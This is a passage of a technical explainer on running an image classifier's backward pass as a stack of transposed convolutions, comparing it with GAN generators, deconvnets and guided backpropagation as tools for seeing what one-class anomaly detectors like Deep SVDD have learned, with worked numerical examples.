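# Using a classifier's backward pass to generate images and to see what a one-class model has learned

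## Classifiers, generators and one-class models

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label, or a score for how strongly the picture belongs to some class. An image generator does the reverse, taking in a code, usually a list of random numbers, and returning a picture. Engineers normally build the two separately. But neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The computation used to find those adjustments, called the *backward pass*, runs from the network's output back through its layers and can continue all the way to the picture. In a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, the backward pass consists largely of the same operation that many generators use to turn codes into pictures. Could a classifier run backwards work as a generator, and would the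 resulting pictures show what it has learned?

Seeing what a model has learned matters most for *one-class models*, which learn to recognise a single kind of data, the normal class, from few or no examples of anything else. A factory may have thousands of photographs of good screws and hardly any of defective ones. A model trained on the good screws can classify a new photograph as normal or not, but its developers can't easily tell which features of the image it relies on.

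### From pixels to a score

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection that researchers often use for testing, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

A convolutional network processes this array in layers. A *convolution* slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into an output array. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The *stride* is the number of pixels the filter moves between positions. With a stride of two, the output is about half as wide and half as high as the input. Each output number depends only on a small region of the input,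 its *receptive field*. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* that these regions keep their relative positions and are larger in deeper layers. *Transposed convolution* spreads each number of a small array over a patch of a larger one.

Between convolutions sits a simple non-linear step, most often the *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it, a stack of convolutions would amount to one big linear operation. A whole layer is then

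$$z_\ell = \sigma(W_\ell \cdot z_{\ell-1} + b_\ell),$$

where $z_{\ell-1}$ is the previous layer's output, $W_\ell$ holds the weights, $b_\ell$ is an optional constant and $\sigma$ is the ReLU or a relative of it.

The CIFAR-10 network in *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) has three convolutional stages with 32, 64 and 128 filters. A "leaky" ReLU follows each stage and shrinks negative numbers to a tenth of their size instead of setting them to zero. A pooling step then keeps only the largest number in every two-by-two block. A final layer reduces the output to 128 numbers, the image's *features*, from which the model computes a single score.

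### Two gradients

A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes with each number it depends on. A network's score depends on its weights and on the image's pixels, so it has one gradient with respect to the weights and another with respect to the pixels.

Training uses the gradient for the weights, adjusting them to reduce the error while the images stay fixed. The *input gradient* is computed with the weights fixed and gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It has the same shape as the image, so it can be displayed as a picture. Adding a small multiple of it to the original image raises the score.

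Computing it takes only the chain rule. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, did this for a one-class score $s$ built on a network $f$:

$$\frac{\partial s(f(x))}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial s(f(x))}{\partial f(x)} \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}.$$

They used the result to visualise the model's decisions. The same derivative can also be used for *input optimisation*, which changes the image step by step along the gradient until the score reaches a chosen value.

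Generative adversarial networks (GANs) already use input gradients to help make images. A GAN consists of a *generator*, which turns codes into images, and a *discriminator*, a classifier that learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. During training, the discriminator's backward pass computes how to change the pixels of a fake image to make it look more real to the discriminator. The pass then continues into the generator to correct its weights, and these corrections accumulate over many rounds. A classifier on its own has no weights trained to make images, which is a first reason to doubt that its input gradient alone will produce anything recognisable.

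GANs can also serve as one-class models. In AnoGAN, a 2017 method that Ruff and colleagues used as a comparison, the GAN is trained only on normal images. For each test image, the method keeps the generator's weights fixed and uses gradients to search for the input code that produces the closest match. If the best match is poor, the test image counts as anomalous.

### Drawing a ball around the normal data

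Most of the one-class models in this report rest on a simpler idea, which is to enclose the normal data in a ball and treat whatever falls outside as anomalous. Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, turned it into a method now known as *support vector data description* (SVDD). Given training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it finds the centre $a$ and radius $R$ that solve

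$$\min_{R,\,a,\,\xi}\; R^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_i - a\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The first term keeps the ball small. The slack $\xi_i$ lets point $i$ lie outside the ball for a penalty weighted by the constant $C$, so the ball need not grow to include a few outliers. The method accepts a new point if its distance from $a$ is at most $R$.

A ball is a crude shape for raw pixels. Two photographs of the same dog, one shifted a little to the left, can lie far apart in 3,072 dimensions. Tax and Duin made the boundary more flexible with kernel functions, which replace the plain comparison of two points with a more elaborate one. Deep SVDD, the method Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the ball and lets a neural network rearrange the data to fit inside it. The network $\phi$, with weights $W$, maps each image to a list of features, and training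 pulls the features of normal images towards a centre $c$:

$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W_\ell\|_F^2.$$

The second term discourages large weights. The centre is the average output of the untrained network on some training data. It stays fixed during training because a movable centre would let the network map every image to the same point. The *anomaly score* of a new image is its squared distance from the centre, $s(x)=\|\phi(x;W)-c\|^2$. The outputs for normal images can be close together only if those images share the features the network computes, so the hope is that the network will extract what the normal class has in common.

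For this score the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x s(x) = 2\,J(x)^{\top}\big(\phi(x;W)-c\big),$$

where $J(x)$ is the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel. In the CIFAR-10 network it has 128 rows and 3,072 columns. Its transpose takes a list of 128 numbers, the image's displacement from the centre, and returns 3,072 numbers, which is a picture. In that quite literal sense the backward pass of a one-class model already has the form of a generator.

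Deep SVDD works much better on simple images than on photographs. The usual test treats one class of a labelled dataset as normal and the rest as anomalies, and measures the AUC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal image. Guessing gives 50%. On handwritten digits Deep SVDD scored between 88% and nearly 100%, depending on the digit. On the photographs in CIFAR-10 it averaged about 65%, and for birds it did barely better than chance.

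A large improvement came from a shortcut. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors against an auxiliary dataset of outliers. For photographs such data costs almost nothing, since the internet holds any number of random pictures that are presumably not normal. The *hypersphere classifier*, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, proposed, combines outlier exposure with the ball. With $y_i=1$ for normal images, $y_i=0$ for outliers and the centre at the origin, it minimises

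$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, y_i\,\|\phi(x_i)\|^2 - (1-y_i)\log\!\big(1-e^{-\|\phi(x_i)\|^2}\big) \Big].$$

The penalty for a normal image is its squared distance from the centre, as in Deep SVDD, and if there are no outliers the formula reduces to that method. The penalty for an outlier increases as it gets closer to the centre, from 0.05 at a squared distance of 3 to about 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1. In practice, the best results came from replacing the squared distance with the pseudo-Huber loss $\sqrt{\|\phi(x)\|^2+1}-1$, which grows more slowly with distance.

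An ordinary two-class classifier divides feature space with a flat boundary and counts everything on one side as normal, however far away it lies. The ball instead encloses the normal region. Ruff and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this would "enforce" a compact region in the space of images. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) uses the weaker word "encourage", which is more accurate. The formula still allows a network to map an image unlike anything in the training data to a point beside the centre.

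With outlier exposure, the hypersphere classifier's average AUC on CIFAR-10 rose to 95.9%. Surprisingly, an ordinary classifier trained with the same outliers did just as well, at 96.1%. Liznerski and colleagues reached 79.3% on a benchmark of ImageNet photographs with a single well-chosen outlier. Ruff's group suspected that each photograph contains informative features at many scales, and performance did fall quickly when they blurred the outliers. Still, one photograph seems unlikely to teach a network what "everything else" looks like. The network may have found a simpler cue that works on the benchmark, and the AUC can't show whether it did. Outlier exposure with random photographs helped little in detecting subtle manufacturing defects.

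### Threshold and boundary

A score becomes a verdict only with a *threshold*, a value $\tau$ above which the model calls an input anomalous. One variant of Deep SVDD learns it along with the weights, by minimising

$$R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,\;\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2-R^2\}$$

plus the same penalty on large weights. The setting $\nu$ caps the share of training images that may end up outside the ball, so $\nu=0.1$ allows at most a tenth. Subtracting $R^2$ from the score puts the threshold at zero. Newer detectors keep this convention. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a model with one ball for each known class, which rejects an input only if it lies outside all of them. The simpler form of Deep SVDD has no radius, and its user has to pick the threshold, for example by deciding what share of normal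 images to reject by mistake.

The *boundary* is the set of all inputs whose score equals the threshold, and an input on or very near it is a *boundary example*. The boundary is a sphere in feature space, but in image space it consists of all the images that the network maps onto that sphere, and its shape is too complicated to draw.

### Why it is hard to see what the model has learned

A classifier that separates cats from dogs has training examples on both sides of its boundary, while a one-class model has them on only one side. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, note that this makes it hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction. One can't judge the fit by counting rejected normal examples, because a model that accepts everything rejects none of them. Estimating how many anomalies a model will accept requires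 an assumption about what anomalies are like.

Tax and Duin assumed that anomalies could be anywhere in the region around the data, and scattered artificial ones there to measure how much space the model accepted. In two dimensions one can look at a plot instead, but in higher dimensions the space grows too fast to sample well. If the normal data fills a cube and the artificial outliers fill a cube with edges 10% longer, the larger cube has 2.6 times the volume in ten dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image the factor is about $10^{127}$, so a random sample would almost never land in the normal region. Even for handwritten digits reduced to about 30 dimensions, Tax and Duin needed 100,000 artificial outliers.

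The score doesn't help much either, because it compresses everything the network has computed into one number, and two images can get the same score for unrelated reasons. That leaves test sets. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) put the error of image detectors on many standard benchmarks at around 1%, but still found it difficult to understand why a detector rejects a particular image. A benchmark that takes aeroplanes as normal and the other nine CIFAR-10 classes as anomalies measures how well a model tells aeroplanes from those nine classes, but doesn't test it on half-built aeroplanes or empty skies.

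Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) give an example from speech in *DROCC*. A voice assistant should wake when someone says "Marvin". Its developers can record that word thoroughly, but the opposite class is every other sound, which no sample can cover completely. An ordinary classifier may learn to respond to "Mar", in which case it would also respond to "Marvelous" and "Martha". Everyday speech contains few such words, so a test set drawn from it could easily fail to reveal the fault.

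The same paper shows how much this kind of fault can reduce a classifier's performance. Goyal's team trained a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then added to the test zeros with half their pixels masked at random, which it should have rejected. With a threshold strict enough to hold false alarms to 3%, the classifier recognised only 54% of the genuine zeros, presumably because it had learned to detect anything that wasn't a one.

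For the wake word, the researchers wrote a list of near misses by hand, such as "Mar", "Vin" and "Marvelous", and had a speech synthesiser read it in a variety of accents. The list could cover only confusions they had thought of. Input optimisation needs no such list because it starts from the model's score and works back to an input.

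## How the backward pass works as a stack of transposed convolutions

Input optimisation requires a new input gradient at every step. In the backward pass, each kind of layer has its own rule for converting the gradient with respect to its outputs into the gradient with respect to its inputs. For a convolution, this rule is a transposed convolution.

### Where the transpose comes from

A convolution only multiplies and adds, so one can write it as $y = Wx$, where $x$ lists the input numbers, $y$ lists the outputs and the matrix $W$ holds the filter's weights. Suppose the later layers turn $y$ into a score $s$, and the backward pass has already found $\partial s/\partial y_i$, the rate at which the score changes with each output. Raising input $x_j$ by a tiny amount raises output $y_i$ by $W_{ij}$ times that amount. One input usually affects several outputs, and the chain rule adds up the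 effects:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial y_i}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_x s = W^{\top}\,\nabla_y s.$$

The forward pass uses a row of $W$ to compute each output, and the backward pass uses a column to compute the derivative with respect to each input. The backward pass therefore multiplies by the transpose, $W^T$.

All of this holds for any layer of the form $y = Wx$. In a convolution, the matrix $W$ consists of a few weights repeated many times, with zeros everywhere else. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, write out the matrix for a three-by-three filter on a four-by-four image. It has four rows, one for each place the filter fits, and sixteen columns, one for each pixel. Each row contains the same nine weights at different positions. The forward pass multiplies by this matrix to turn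 sixteen numbers into four, and multiplying by its transpose turns four numbers into sixteen using the same nine weights.

A generator's transposed convolution layer uses this operation as its forward pass. Its own backward pass is an ordinary convolution, since transposing twice gives back $W$. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014) uses the operation to enlarge coarse maps of object labels to full size, and calls it trivial to implement because it "simply reverses the forward and backward passes of convolution". According to Dumoulin and Visin, software usually implements the layer as the gradient of a convolution. So a typical generator makes its images with a routine that programmers wrote for training classifiers.

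Many papers call transposed convolution "deconvolution". Dumoulin and Visin advise against the name because a true deconvolution would undo a convolution. A transposed convolution is only guaranteed to return an array of the original shape, and how closely its values match the original depends on the weights. Lecture slides by Batra list the names "upconvolution", "fractionally strided convolution", "backward strided convolution" and "Deconvolution (bad)".

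### A worked example

Take an "image" of five pixels in a row, $(1, 0, 2, 1, 1)$, and a single filter with weights $(1, 2, -1)$ and a stride of two. The filter fits in two places, so the matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first output is $1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 0 - 1\cdot 2 = -1$ and the second is $1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1 - 1\cdot 1 = 3$. A ReLU turns these into 0 and 3. The score is their sum, which is 3.

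The backward pass starts from the score. Because the score is a plain sum, it rises by one for each unit of increase in either ReLU output, so the derivatives at that point are $(1, 1)$. Next comes the ReLU. The first unit received $-1$ and put out zero, and it would still put out zero if its input rose slightly, so its derivative is zero. The second unit was active and passes its derivative on unchanged. The *ReLU mask*, the record of which units were active, is therefore $(0, 1)$, and it turns $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$. Multiplying by the transpose gives the input gradient:

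$$W^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = (0,\; 0,\; 1,\; 2,\; -1).$$

The gradient at the input is a copy of the filter, placed where the filter matched. It is zero at the first two pixels because small changes to them don't affect the score.

Adding 0.1 times the gradient to the image gives $(1, 0, 2.1, 1.2, 0.9)$. The outputs are now $-1.1$ and $3.6$, and the score has risen from 3 to 3.6. This rise of 0.6 equals the first-order estimate, which is 0.1 times the sum of the gradient's squared entries, or $0.1 \times 6$. The estimate is exact only because the mask stayed the same. Subtracting 0.5 times the gradient from the original image instead leaves neither output above zero. Both units are then off and the gradient is zero at every pixel, so input optimisation has no direction to follow.

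The same weights can serve as a generator layer. Fed the code $(1, 1)$, the layer computes

$$W^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = (1,2,-1,0,0) + (0,0,1,2,-1) = (1,\; 2,\; 0,\; 2,\; -1).$$

The transposed convolution places one copy of the filter for each number in the code, two pixels apart, and adds the copies where they overlap. The backward pass started from the same two numbers and used the same matrix, but it produced a different picture because the mask had removed the first copy.

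### Stride, ReLU and pooling in reverse

A stride of two shrinks the array in the forward pass and spreads the numbers out in the backward pass. One way to carry out the transposed convolution is to take the incoming pair $(a, b)$, insert a zero between its entries, add two zeros at each end and slide the reversed filter $(-1, 2, 1)$ along the result one pixel at a time:

$$(0, 0, a, 0, b, 0, 0) \;\longrightarrow\; (a,\; 2a,\; b-a,\; 2b,\; -b).$$

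Setting $a=0$ and $b=1$ gives the gradient from the example, and setting both to 1 gives the generator's output. The filter now moves half a step at a time relative to the original numbers, which explains the name "fractionally strided convolution". A filter with $k$ weights and a stride of $s$ turns $n$ numbers into $s(n-1)+k$, so two become five here. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2018), a step-by-step derivation of the backward pass, describes the result as an upsampling of the error signal. It also notes that working software computes the same result in faster ways, since multiplying by all those zeros wastes time.

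A ReLU layer multiplies each incoming derivative by 1 if its unit was active and by 0 if it wasn't. A leaky ReLU replaces the 0 with a small number, such as 0.1 in Deep SVDD's CIFAR-10 network, so some of the derivative always gets through.

Max-pooling works similarly. The forward pass stores the position of the largest number in each block. The backward pass sends the derivative to that position and zeros to the others, because a small change to a number that wasn't the largest has no effect on the output. If a block holds 4, 1, 0 and 2, pooling outputs 4, and the backward pass turns a derivative of 5 into 5, 0, 0 and 0. The convolutions in Deep SVDD's CIFAR-10 network move one pixel at a time, so the enlargement in the backward pass happens at the pooling layers. Each one doubles the width and height and fills three of every four positions with zeros.

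Put together, these rules give the matrix that carries a list of feature derivatives back to the pixels. Writing $M_\ell$ for the mask of layer $\ell$, and leaving out pooling,

$$J(x)^{\top} = W_1^{\top} M_1\, W_2^{\top} M_2 \cdots W_{L-1}^{\top} M_{L-1}\, W_L^{\top}.$$

The constants $b_\ell$ don't appear in the backward pass, because adding a constant doesn't change a derivative. The image $x$ affects the backward pass only through the masks. Once the forward pass has set them, the backward pass is linear, so doubling the numbers fed in at the top doubles every pixel of the picture.

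### A classifier's backward pass beside a GAN generator

The closest comparison is the *deep convolutional GAN*, or DCGAN, which Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) introduced in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* as a design that trains stably. Its generator maps a hundred random numbers to a small array with many channels, then applies four fractionally strided convolutions to produce a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. Its discriminator, the classifier in this comparison, takes an image of that size and returns the probability that it is real.

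*DCGAN Tutorial* (Inkawhich, 2018) gives code for both networks, written with the PyTorch software library. All the filters are four by four. The generator's first step is also a transposed convolution, so the generator has five in total. The table follows the generator forwards and the discriminator backwards. The weight counts leave out batch normalisation, a step between layers that rescales and shifts each channel.

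| Array after each step | Weights used by the generator | Weights used by the discriminator's backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 random numbers | 1 number |
| 4 × 4, 512 channels | 819,200 | 8,192 |
| 8 × 8, 256 channels | 2,097,152 | 2,097,152 |
| 16 × 16, 128 channels | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| 32 × 32, 64 channels | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| 64 × 64, 3 channels | 3,072 | 3,072 |

After the start, the arrays in the discriminator's backward pass and the generator's forward pass have the same size at every step. Both computations go from small arrays with hundreds of channels to large ones with three, one for each colour. In the last four layers the weights also have the same arrangement, so a programmer could copy them from the discriminator into the generator and the program would run, but it probably wouldn't draw anything recognisable.

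Training adjusted the discriminator's weights only to improve its classifications, and never optimized them to produce a good image when the network is run in reverse.

The backward pass also has no biases. In Inkawhich's code the convolutions have none either, but batch normalisation adds a learned shift to each channel after every generator layer except the last. These shifts give the generator an easy way to produce typical colours whatever latent code it receives. Once training is over, the backward pass through batch normalisation keeps the rescaling but drops the shift, so an input gradient has no default colours. Its entries can be positive or negative, and they describe a change to an image. The generator also ends with a tanh function, which squeezes every value into the range that the software displays as a colour. The backward pass has no equivalent, so anyone who wants to look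 at a gradient has to rescale it first.

A bigger difference is that the generator's masks depend on its code, while those in the backward pass depend on the current image. The generator applies a ReLU at every layer to values computed from the code, which therefore determines which units are active. The backward pass uses masks stored during the forward pass, which record for each of the discriminator's 122,880 leaky ReLU units whether the derivative will pass in full or shrink to a fifth. Its code is a single number, and since the pass is linear, changing that number only makes the same picture stronger or fainter. A DCGAN trained on photographs of bedrooms generates a different bedroom for each new set of random numbers, but a backward pass from a single score can produce a different picture only if it starts from a different image.

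A one-class model such as Deep SVDD has a richer code, since its backward pass starts from 128 numbers. But those numbers are the image's displacement from the centre, so they depend on the current image, as the masks do. This makes it hard to tell how much of a gradient picture comes from the weights and how much from the image.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *A Backward Pass Through a CNN Using a Generative Model*, tried to remove this dependence on an image. They kept a trained image classifier fixed and built a separate top-down path through its layers, with new filters instead of the classifier's transposed weights. At each layer, the model chooses one of several sets of filters and shifts the result by a few positions. These choices replace the positions that pooling would have stored. With no input image, the model makes the choices at random and generates an aeroplane. The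 samples varied in shape and viewpoint, but the team had to train the filters on 3,000 computer-rendered aeroplanes, and the model could generate only aeroplanes.

### Deconvnets and guided backpropagation

The connection between generators and backward passes is older than the DCGAN. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) traces the layers of the DCGAN generator to the *deconvnet*. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) attached a deconvnet to a trained classifier to find out what its units respond to. Deconvnets were introduced in 2011 as a way of learning features without labels, but Zeiler and Fergus did not use them for learning.

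The method starts with a forward pass on a photograph. The user picks one active unit and sets every other unit in its layer to zero. The deconvnet then repeats three operations until it reaches the pixels. First, it undoes the pooling by putting each number back in its stored position, which Zeiler and Fergus call a "switch". Next, it applies a ReLU to keep the reconstructed features non-negative, as the originals were. Finally, it applies the transposed filters.

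The nine image patches that most activated one unit in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the deconvnet pictures showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background, not the objects in front. Pictures of an earlier network's second layer contained artefacts caused by the large stride in its first layer. Zeiler and Fergus reduced that stride from four to two and the filter width from eleven to seven, and classification improved. They warned that the pictures are "not samples from the model". Each one resembles a piece of the input photograph because the switches come from that photograph.

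Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compared the deconvnet with the gradient layer by layer. Both apply the same flipped filters at a convolution, and both send the signal to the stored position of the maximum at a max-pooling layer. They differ only at the ReLU, where the gradient uses the mask from the forward pass and the deconvnet applies a new ReLU to the backward signal. The gradient is also more general because it can start from any unit, including the final class score, while Zeiler and Fergus had used the deconvnet only on convolutional layers.

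In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two ReLU rules into a third, *guided backpropagation*, which passes a signal only if both rules would pass it. Let $z$ be the unit's input in the forward pass and $R$ the signal arriving from the layer above. The bracket $[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

| $z$ | $R$ | Backpropagation: $R\,[z>0]$ | Deconvnet: $R\,[R>0]$ | Guided: $R\,[z>0]\,[R>0]$ |
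|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that information from the lower layers and the image determines what backpropagation blocks, while the signal from the higher layers determines what the deconvnet blocks.

Of the three rules, a generator uses the deconvnet's. In the five-pixel example, the signal reaching the ReLU is $(1, 1)$. Both entries are positive, so the deconvnet passes both and returns $(1, 2, 0, 2, -1)$, the same output the generator layer produced from the code $(1, 1)$. This output differs from the gradient. Adding 0.1 times it to the image raises the score only to 3.5, although it changes the image more than the gradient step did. Guided backpropagation matches the gradient in this example because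 no negative signal reaches the ReLU, but it generally doesn't. Springenberg and colleagues point out that neither their method nor the deconvnet computes a true gradient. Only backpropagation guarantees that a small enough step along its output will raise the score, provided the gradient isn't zero.

The case for guided backpropagation rests on how its pictures look. Springenberg and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet that used strides in place of pooling, so it stored no switches. On this network, the deconvnet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers, while guided backpropagation worked well. When they replaced the strides with max-pooling after training to give the deconvnet its switches, guided backpropagation still looked clearly better. Adding pooling so late might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network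 trained with pooling from the start and got the same result. They suggested that the pattern of active ReLUs substitutes for the missing switches. If so, some of the sharpness comes from the photograph. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative derivative, which removes the evidence against the unit's response. Someone asking why a one-class model rejected an image would want to see both the pixels that raised the anomaly score and the pixels that lowered it.

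Radford and colleagues used guided backpropagation on the DCGAN's discriminator. After training on bedrooms, some of its last-layer features responded to beds and windows. The same procedure on random filters showed nothing meaningful. The architecture was the same in both cases, so here the trained weights clearly contributed something.

### The backward pass as a decoder

*Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks* (Im, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) describes the backward pass as part of an image generator. It starts from a method that draws a picture by adjusting its pixels until the picture's features in a fixed network match those of a reference image. The method reduces $\|f_x - f_I\|^2$, where $f_x$ and $f_I$ are the features of the current picture and the reference. The forward pass extracts $f_x$, so it acts as an encoder. The backward pass turns the difference $f_x - f_I$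 into a change to the pixels, which the paper likens to passing the difference through a "decoder" network. These changes accumulate in the picture over repeated steps.

They define this decoder as the "linearized, inverse network that computes the backward pass". The stored masks do make the pass linear, but "inverse" is too strong, for the same reason that "deconvolution" is.

Deep SVDD's anomaly score, $\|\phi(x;W)-c\|^2$, has the same form as their matching cost, with the centre $c$ in place of the reference features. Its backward pass is therefore a decoder in their sense, and stepping against the gradient changes the picture so that its features move towards the centre. The analogy is imperfect because the centre is an average of feature lists, and there may be no picture whose features equal it. When the target comes from a reference image, at least that image is certain to match.

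Im and colleagues kept the loop of encoder, decoder and canvas in their own generator, but trained the encoder and decoder from scratch as a GAN, with layers modelled on the DCGAN. With a single step, their model is almost identical to a DCGAN. It has the structure of the backward pass but uses none of a classifier's weights, so its results support the structure but don't show that transposed classifier weights can generate images.

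### Checkerboard patterns

Image generators and gradient computations both use transposed convolutions, so they share a defect. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces a fine grid that appeared in the output of many image generators, especially in areas of strong colour, to the way copies of a filter overlap.

In the five-pixel example, the two copies overlap at the middle pixel only. With a longer code the pattern repeats. Four numbers, a filter of width three and a stride of two give nine pixels, which receive

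$$1,\; 1,\; 2,\; 1,\; 2,\; 1,\; 2,\; 1,\; 1$$

contributions. If all the weights and all the numbers in the code were equal, every other pixel in the middle would come out twice as bright as its neighbours. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others, and the result looks like a checkerboard. It happens whenever the stride doesn't divide the filter width evenly. Several such layers in a row can produce grids at several scales.

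In principle, a generator could learn weights that cancel the pattern. Odena and colleagues found that networks have difficulty doing this in practice, and that milder patterns appear even when the filters overlap evenly, as the filters of width four and stride two do in Inkawhich's DCGAN. The grid was visible in the output of untrained generators with random weights, so training can't have caused it. It disappeared when the researchers enlarged the array by repeating pixels and then applied an ordinary convolution.

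The same patterns appear in input gradients. DeepDream, a Google program from 2015 that exaggerates whatever a classifier detects in a picture, produced severe artefacts when it applied the network at one fixed position. Moving the position at every step reduced them, because grids at different offsets partly cancel. Max-pooling seems to add fine noise that is less regular. Deep SVDD's CIFAR-10 network avoids uneven overlap because its convolutions move one pixel at a time and its pooling blocks don't overlap. Its pooling layers could still produce the fine noise.

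Checkerboard artefacts can also pass from a discriminator's backward pass into the generator trained on its gradients. Odena and colleagues trained GANs whose generators had no tendency of their own to produce checkerboards. The generated images showed strong artefacts when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of two, but only very mild ones when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

Uneven overlap also makes some pixels affect the score much more than their neighbours, for reasons unrelated to the data. Odena and colleagues speculated that this could make adversarial examples worse, since small changes to those few pixels might have an outsized effect, but they didn't test the idea. The immediate risk in inspecting a one-class model is mistaking the grid for something the model learned. The designer of a generator can switch to a different way of enlarging arrays, but a trained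 classifier's backward pass is fixed by its forward layers. One can check for this problem by computing the gradient again with random weights in the same architecture. Any grid that remains comes from the strides and filter sizes, not from the normal data.

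## When transposed weights can recover an image

How closely a transposed convolution restores the original values depends on the weights and on how much the forward pass threw away.

### Transpose and inverse

If a layer computes $y = Wx$, applying the transpose to the result gives $W^{\top}Wx$. This recovers every possible image $x$, apart from a change in brightness, only if $W^{\top}W$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Each entry of $W^{\top}W$ is the dot product of two columns of $W$, so the columns must be orthogonal (the dot product of any two different columns is zero) and have equal lengths.

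Compare two layers that each take in two pixels:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\;\; A^{\top}A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\;\; B^{\top}B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Layer $A$ turns the image $(3, 1)$ into $(4, 2)$, and its transpose gives $(6, 2)$, which is the image at twice the brightness. Layer $B$ turns the same image into $(4, 1)$, and its transpose gives $(4, 5)$, so the darker pixel is now the brighter one. The image can still be recovered exactly from layer $B$'s output, but not with the transpose. The second output is the 1, and subtracting it from the first gives the 3.

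Larger matrices behave the same way. Every matrix stretches certain perpendicular directions by factors called *singular values*. Applying the matrix and then its transpose multiplies each direction by its singular value squared, whereas an inverse would undo the stretch. If two singular values are 10 and 1, the transpose shows the first direction a hundred times too strongly relative to the second. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) points out that the transpose agrees with the best available inverse only if every nonzero singular value equals one. Shu therefore fits correction matrices to the backward signal, layer by layer, before using it to estimate an input.

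### What the forward pass throws away

The five-pixel layer from the worked example has only two outputs, and five columns with two entries each can't all be orthogonal. The layer gives $-1$ and $3$ for both $(1, 0, 2, 1, 1)$ and $(2, 0, 3, 1, 2)$, so no method can determine from the outputs alone which image produced them. Applying the transpose to these outputs gives $(-1, -2, 4, 6, -3)$, which resembles neither image.

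The ReLU discards more by setting the $-1$ to zero, but a network can be built to avoid this loss. In *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017) consider filters that come in opposite pairs, $w$ and $-w$. Whatever the ReLU removes from one output survives in the other, and if the filters are also orthogonal and of length one, the transpose restores the image exactly. This pairing requires twice as many outputs. *Deep ReLU networks* (2024) studies the general requirement, called "injectivity capacity", which is the smallest ratio of outputs to inputs at which only one input fits each output.

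Classifiers have far fewer outputs than inputs. A one-class model such as Deep SVDD goes further, because its training aims to remove the differences between normal images. If training succeeded perfectly, every normal image would have the same features, and nobody could tell from them which image the network had received.

### Reversing a network with random-like weights

Large random matrices are nearly orthogonal even when they aren't designed to be. In the dot product of two long lists of random numbers with mean zero, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the rows of its weight matrix $W$ are therefore nearly orthogonal, and $WW^{\top}$ is close to a multiple of the identity, although $W^{\top}W$ isn't.

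The five-pixel layer has this property by luck:

$$WW^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}6&-1\\-1&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

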